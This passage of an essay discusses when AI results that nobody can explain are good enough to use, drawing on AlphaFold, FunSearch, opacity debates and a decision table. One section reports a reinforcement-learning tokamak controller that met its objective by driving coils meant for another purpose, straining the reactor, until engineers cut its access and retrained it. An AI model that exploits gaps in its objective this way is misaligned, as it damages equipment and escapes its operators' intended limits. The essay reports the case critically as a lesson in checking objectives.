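The rule should catch authors who can't describe their own result. It is less likely to catch someone who has rehearsed a script that a model wrote, because nobody can interrupt a recording to ask questions. One of the committee's worries was about speakers who can't answer basic questions, and the video doesn't test for that. Recording a video resembles the last of the five practical tests, teaching someone else, but lacks the new questions that make that test work.

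The number of submissions is part of the difficulty. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and STOC's public list for 2027 has 1,665. Watching every video would take about 700 hours, or seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. Ten minutes of live questions per paper would take about 280 hours and test more, but would be harder to schedule. The committee calls its rules experiments, and authors won't hear its decisions until February 2027.

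Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, would go much further. He suggests that journals replace authorship with co-ownership, which any mathematician could claim, even after publication, by showing that they understand the paper as well as an author is expected to today. He concedes that this would take an immense amount of time, since explaining one paper in full to a sceptical audience can fill a graduate course. But he points out that mathematicians will have more time if they no longer write the papers.

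## When an unexplained result is good enough

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked, and patients would have gained nothing by waiting. People who get an unexplained result from an AI search also have to choose whether to use it or wait for an explanation, usually with much less experience to rely on.

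### What checking alone allows

How far people can rely on a result depends on how they checked it. A proof covers every case of its theorem, so Strassen's scheme works for all matrices, whether or not the user knows about the triangle. Because Lean confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians can also rely on the hundreds of theorems that assumed it, although few mathematicians can follow the proof.

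Tests can miss rare failures and failures under new conditions. Suppose a machine-designed part has passed 300 tests without a failure. A part that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The tests therefore make a failure rate well above 1% unlikely, but a company that uses the part 10,000 times a year could still see dozens of failures. This estimate also assumes that the part will be used under the same conditions as in the tests. A warehouse can use FunSearch's bin-packing rule on items like those in the tests, but it should test the rule again before it starts shipping many tiny items.

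An unexplained result can also give people something to explain. Georgescu's *Science Needs Scientists* recounts how Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou simulated a chain of masses and springs in 1953, on one of the first electronic computers. They made the springs slightly irregular and expected the energy to end up evenly spread along the chain. Instead, it spread out and then came back. The puzzle drew people to study such systems, which led to the discovery of solitons, waves that keep their shape as they travel.

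Finally, a result can show that something is possible even if nobody should use the result itself. A controller for a fusion reactor in Switzerland is one example.

### The controller that strained the reactor

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for fusion. Instabilities can grow within milliseconds (*Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, 2025), so a control system has to constantly adjust the currents in the magnetic coils. Engineers traditionally build this system from separate feedback loops for the plasma's current, shape and position.

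Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne tried reinforcement learning instead. They trained a neural network on a simulator of the centre's tokamak, TCV, and then used it to control the real machine. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) describes how the network reads the magnetic measurements and sends commands to 19 coils. Martin Riedmiller, one of the project's leaders, says in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues that the first successful controller held the plasma stable for two seconds. He says the physicists were in awe "because they thought it wasn't possible".

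But the controller had used coils installed for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The objective rewarded control of the plasma and left out the strain. More tests of the plasma would have shown the same success until something broke.

The physicists recognised the danger because they knew what the coils were for, and no engineer who knew the machine would have used them that way. They agreed that the controller had found a new strategy but asked DeepMind not to use it again. The team then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it. The retrained controller managed the plasma without straining the machine.

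Knowing which coils the network used and what that did to the machine was enough to fix this, so nobody had to explain the network. Anyone who wants to use an unexplained result can likewise list what the objective leaves out, such as heat, wear and cost, and measure them directly. The list will only be as good as its writers' knowledge. The physicists in Lausanne had years of experience with their tokamak, but nobody has that with a new kind of machine.

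### AlphaFold and the folding problem

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the strongest case for using results without an explanation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, biologists typically had to get cells to make large amounts of the protein, purify it and grow a crystal from it, as Bever (2026) recalls in *AlphaFold AI Program Reshapes Research*. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids. DeepMind trained it on structures that laboratories had already measured, and it compares each protein with related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein.

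The evidence that AlphaFold works is unusually good. In a regular competition, entrants use the sequences of proteins to predict their structures, which laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was about 92 out of 100, and experts consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experiment. AlphaFold also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, so users have some warning of which parts may be wrong.

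Two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Mizrahi's *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* quotes the prize announcement, which says that AlphaFold had predicted the structures of virtually all 200 million known proteins and that more than two million people in 190 countries had used it. Their work included studying antibiotic resistance and enzymes that break down plastic.

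Biologists have also used AlphaFold to find out which proteins work together. In 2024 Andrea Pauli's group in Vienna and its collaborators used a version of it to look for partners of proteins that sperm need for fertilisation. The program predicted that a protein called Tmem81 forms a cluster with two of those proteins. The researchers then showed in experiments that the three proteins interact, and that male zebrafish and mice without Tmem81 are infertile.

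By August 2026 DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. According to Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, the system had largely done what it was built to do, and researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. For example, Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold2 was used to build an open atlas that vastly enlarges the set of predicted structures.

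None of this explains how a protein folds. If each of 100 amino acids could take just three positions, the chain would have 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Many proteins fold in less than a second, which is too fast to try them all. AlphaFold predicts the final shape without describing the steps or forces that lead to it. Mizrahi quotes the biophysicist Shi-Jie Chen and colleagues, who compare this to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why".

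When one amino acid in a protein is changed, AlphaFold often predicts nearly the same shape, even if the change would make the real protein unfold. Someone studying a disease caused by misfolding therefore needs other methods.

For most users, AlphaFold replaces a measurement. Their own questions begin once they have a protein's structure, and they can leave folding unexplained because their work doesn't depend on an explanation. The Transmitter's essay on AI in neuroscience says that AlphaFold "replaces the step where understanding would have happened". That seems too harsh, because determining a structure by crystallography doesn't explain folding either.

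### Whether opacity is the real problem

Philosophers disagree about how much it matters that nobody can follow a network's reasoning. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that understanding is limited mainly by *link uncertainty*, a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it is supposed to represent. She thinks opacity gets too much of the blame.

One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which doesn't involve a network. Two kinds of people live on a grid, and a person moves if fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own kind. The grid ends up segregated. Anyone can understand the rules, but the model couldn't explain a real city until researchers had evidence that such preferences affect where people move.

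Sullivan then compares three networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Future diseases, from medical records | Partial: the network seems to rely partly on doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Sexual orientation, from dating photographs | Weak: the network picks up grooming and photographic habits |

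The developers of the third network thought it supported a theory about hormones before birth. Given five photographs of each person, the network scored 91% for men and 83% for women. But hormones before birth don't determine how people pose for a dating site, so the scores are poor evidence for the theory.

The best objection is that people can't test the right link if they don't know what the network responds to. A network trained to predict deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. They died less often, but only because hospitals already gave them extra care. A hospital that used the network to decide whom to treat could have sent patients with asthma home. Researchers saw the danger because they had also trained a model made of readable rules on the same patients, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk.

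Sullivan discusses this case in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, a reply to other critics. She says the network found a real pattern but didn't represent what the doctors cared about, the risk without treatment. In her view, how much people need to know about a model depends on what they want to understand and how much is at stake. She adds that comparing the model with a readable one is one way to strengthen the link between the model and what it is used to understand.

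This narrows the disagreement between the two sides. The network's weights contain nothing about hospital policy, so inspecting them would not have been enough to explain why asthma lowered the predicted risk. But someone had to know that it did before they could ask why.

Duede (2022) argues in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that scientists can often avoid the problem by getting an idea from a network and justifying it another way. In the work on knots, the network predicted the signature correctly about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. This convinced the mathematicians that a connection existed, but they proved their theorem without relying on the network's predictions.

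Duede's other example is a network that forecasts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, it rated the place with the aftershock higher 85% of the time, compared with 58% for the best existing theory. The researchers compared the network's forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. None of the three was an input or output of the network. Geophysicists could then study these quantities without the network.

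A network can also lead people to use methods that are more complicated than necessary. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the aftershock network's score using a formula based on the distance from the earthquake and how far the fault slipped, with two adjustable constants. Duede could reply that this is how the process should work, because the network only showed that better forecasts were possible and other methods had to find the reason.

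He acknowledges that his argument doesn't cover cases where people use the output itself, such as protein structure prediction. Mizrahi concludes that scientists should use opaque systems like AlphaFold only to generate ideas, never to justify them, because "the computer said so" is not a scientific reason.

That rule is too strict. A model's success in blind tests is a reason to believe its predictions in similar cases, just as a thermometer's record is a reason to believe its next reading. Duede replies that in most sciences a good record is not enough. Scientists are right to require more when a case is unlike those in the tests. A biologist can reasonably rely on a high-confidence prediction for an ordinary protein, but should measure a protein unlike any found in nature.

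### Whether people need to understand at all

In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, Schwartz (2022) thinks the demand for understanding reflects a bias towards human ways of thinking. Schwartz, a physicist, gives the example of networks that recognise top quarks from the particles they decay into. These networks outperform methods based on physicists' knowledge. People can extract a few simple quantities from such a network, but he says the whole network always performs better than those quantities alone, and that this extra performance is what makes it powerful. He expects the unexplained part to grow, and thinks people may never be able to understand some of the machines' concepts, just as a cat can't understand calculus.

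The extra performance isn't always worth having, though. The formula for dark matter that Cranmer and colleagues extracted did worse than their network on halos like those in the training data, but better on the densest halos, which weren't used to fit either one. People have also understood some results that no person had found, including the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. These cases don't rule out Schwartz's prediction about future machines, but they are a good reason to try to understand a result before accepting it unexplained.

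In *On interpretability in AI*, Golubeva (2022) objects that people don't know where a system will fail unless they understand it. She describes a network that classified X-rays well for one laboratory and badly for another. It relied largely on the markers that laboratories put in the margins of their images. After its developers fixed this, its performance still varied with image size, scanner type, and patients' age and ethnicity.

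Schwartz's defenders could answer that testing revealed the problem. In Malone's *AI's black box problem*, the theoretical physicist David Sutherland says that being able to reproduce results matters more than interpreting them. The particle physicist Caterina Doglioni adds that large review committees check nearly everything in her field. But repeating the X-ray test on the first laboratory's images would have given the same good score. Only images from elsewhere revealed the failure, and researchers had to remove parts of the images to find the cause. Golubeva is right that people need to know something about how a system works, but they may not need to understand all of it.

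Another argument is that discovery doesn't require understanding. Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, define a discovery as revealing or bridging a gap in knowledge. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell noticed odd marks on a radio telescope's chart and kept investigating. She couldn't explain them at first, but she had discovered pulsars. By the same standard, Duede and Friedman credit FunSearch with discovering its bin-packing rule, because mathematicians knew that better rules must exist but not what they were.

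They report that some scientists think a discoverer needs standing in the scientific community. They reply that an outsider whom everyone ignored could still make a discovery, and that standing depends on customs, which can change. A better objection is that their reason for excluding calculators could also exclude FunSearch. They don't count a calculator as a discoverer because it only speeds up work that people could do in principle, but a person could also have written FunSearch's short rule. They answer that the researchers couldn't have found the rule on their own, which may be true but is hard to prove.

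For someone deciding whether to use a result, it matters more what else understanding does. Duede and Friedman point out that a scientist who can explain why a finding matters helps others decide where to spend time and money. If machines make discoveries without doing this, institutions will need another way to sort them. (Their view is compatible with De Toffoli and Duede's complaint about unreadable proofs, because a machine could discover that a theorem is true without giving mathematicians the kind of proof they want.)

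Georgescu accepts that AI will make more discoveries but argues that understanding is also an aim of science. She follows de Regt in holding that a theory is intelligible only to people with the skill to use it, and scientists acquire that skill by doing research. A reader commenting on her essay asks why another layer of AI tools couldn't apply the theories instead. De Regt's criterion doesn't rule that out. Georgescu's argument shows that people must take part in science to understand it, but not that science would fail without them.

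The Transmitter's essay defends understanding on more practical grounds. The main US agencies for health research and science spend more than $50 billion a year, about 250 times the budget of the national arts agency, and the essay argues that the beauty of understanding isn't why the public pays so much. Most people would probably be satisfied with predictions alone if they led to new drugs, but understanding carries over to problems that nobody had in mind. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that certain brain cells respond to edges at particular angles, and their work later inspired networks that recognise images. By contrast, the network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted positions accurately but gave the wrong forces. This defence would apply equally if machines did the understanding, so it supports looking for explanations more than it supports Georgescu's claim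 about people.

### How to decide

Whether an unexplained result is good enough depends mostly on how serious a failure would be, how far the conditions of use are from those tested, how much the result needs to generalise, and how much effort it would take to explain. These factors can conflict, as these cases show.

| Result | Cost of failure | Distance from tests | Need to generalise | Price of explaining | Sensible choice |
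|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin-packing rule for a warehouse | A few extra bins | Small, if the items are similar | Low | Minutes | Use it |
| AlphaFold structure for planning an experiment | A wasted experiment | Small for most natural proteins | Low | Very high | Use it, then test |
| First fusion controller | A broken machine | Large for anything the simulator omits | Moderate | Low for the coils, high for the network | Check the strain first |
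| New gravitational-wave detector | Years of work and a great deal of money | Large, since nobody has built one | High | Months or more | Explain it before building |

How serious a failure is depends partly on how soon people would notice it and whether they could undo the damage. A warehouse can go back to its old rule the next day if a new one fails. When an error could be serious, more tests may not be enough. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that higher stakes call for both stronger evidence from outside the model and more transparency within it.

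It is easy to underestimate how far conditions are from those in which a result was tested, because they can change without anyone noticing. The images from the second laboratory were still X-rays, so the difference was easy to miss. Using a result can also change the conditions. Doctors who followed the pneumonia network would have stopped giving asthma patients the extra care that kept them alive. It therefore helps to ask what will change once people use the result, and to test it under those new conditions before relying on it.

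Whether a result needs to generalise depends on what the user plans to do with it. Someone who wants to run one tokamak can train one controller. Researchers trained a separate controller for DIII-D, an American tokamak, using a different simulator. An engineer who knew why a strategy worked could judge whether it would suit the next machine before anyone trained a controller for it.

Explaining a result takes time and sometimes reduces performance. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note that several writers expect more interpretable medical AI to be less accurate, and a patient might reasonably prefer the more accurate diagnosis. The team that designed gravitational-wave detectors gave up half of one design's sensitivity to make it simple enough to explain. It could still keep the original, since people can study a simplified version without having to build it. A partial explanation may also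 be enough. The physicists in Lausanne needed to know which coils the controller was using but could leave the rest of the network unexplained.
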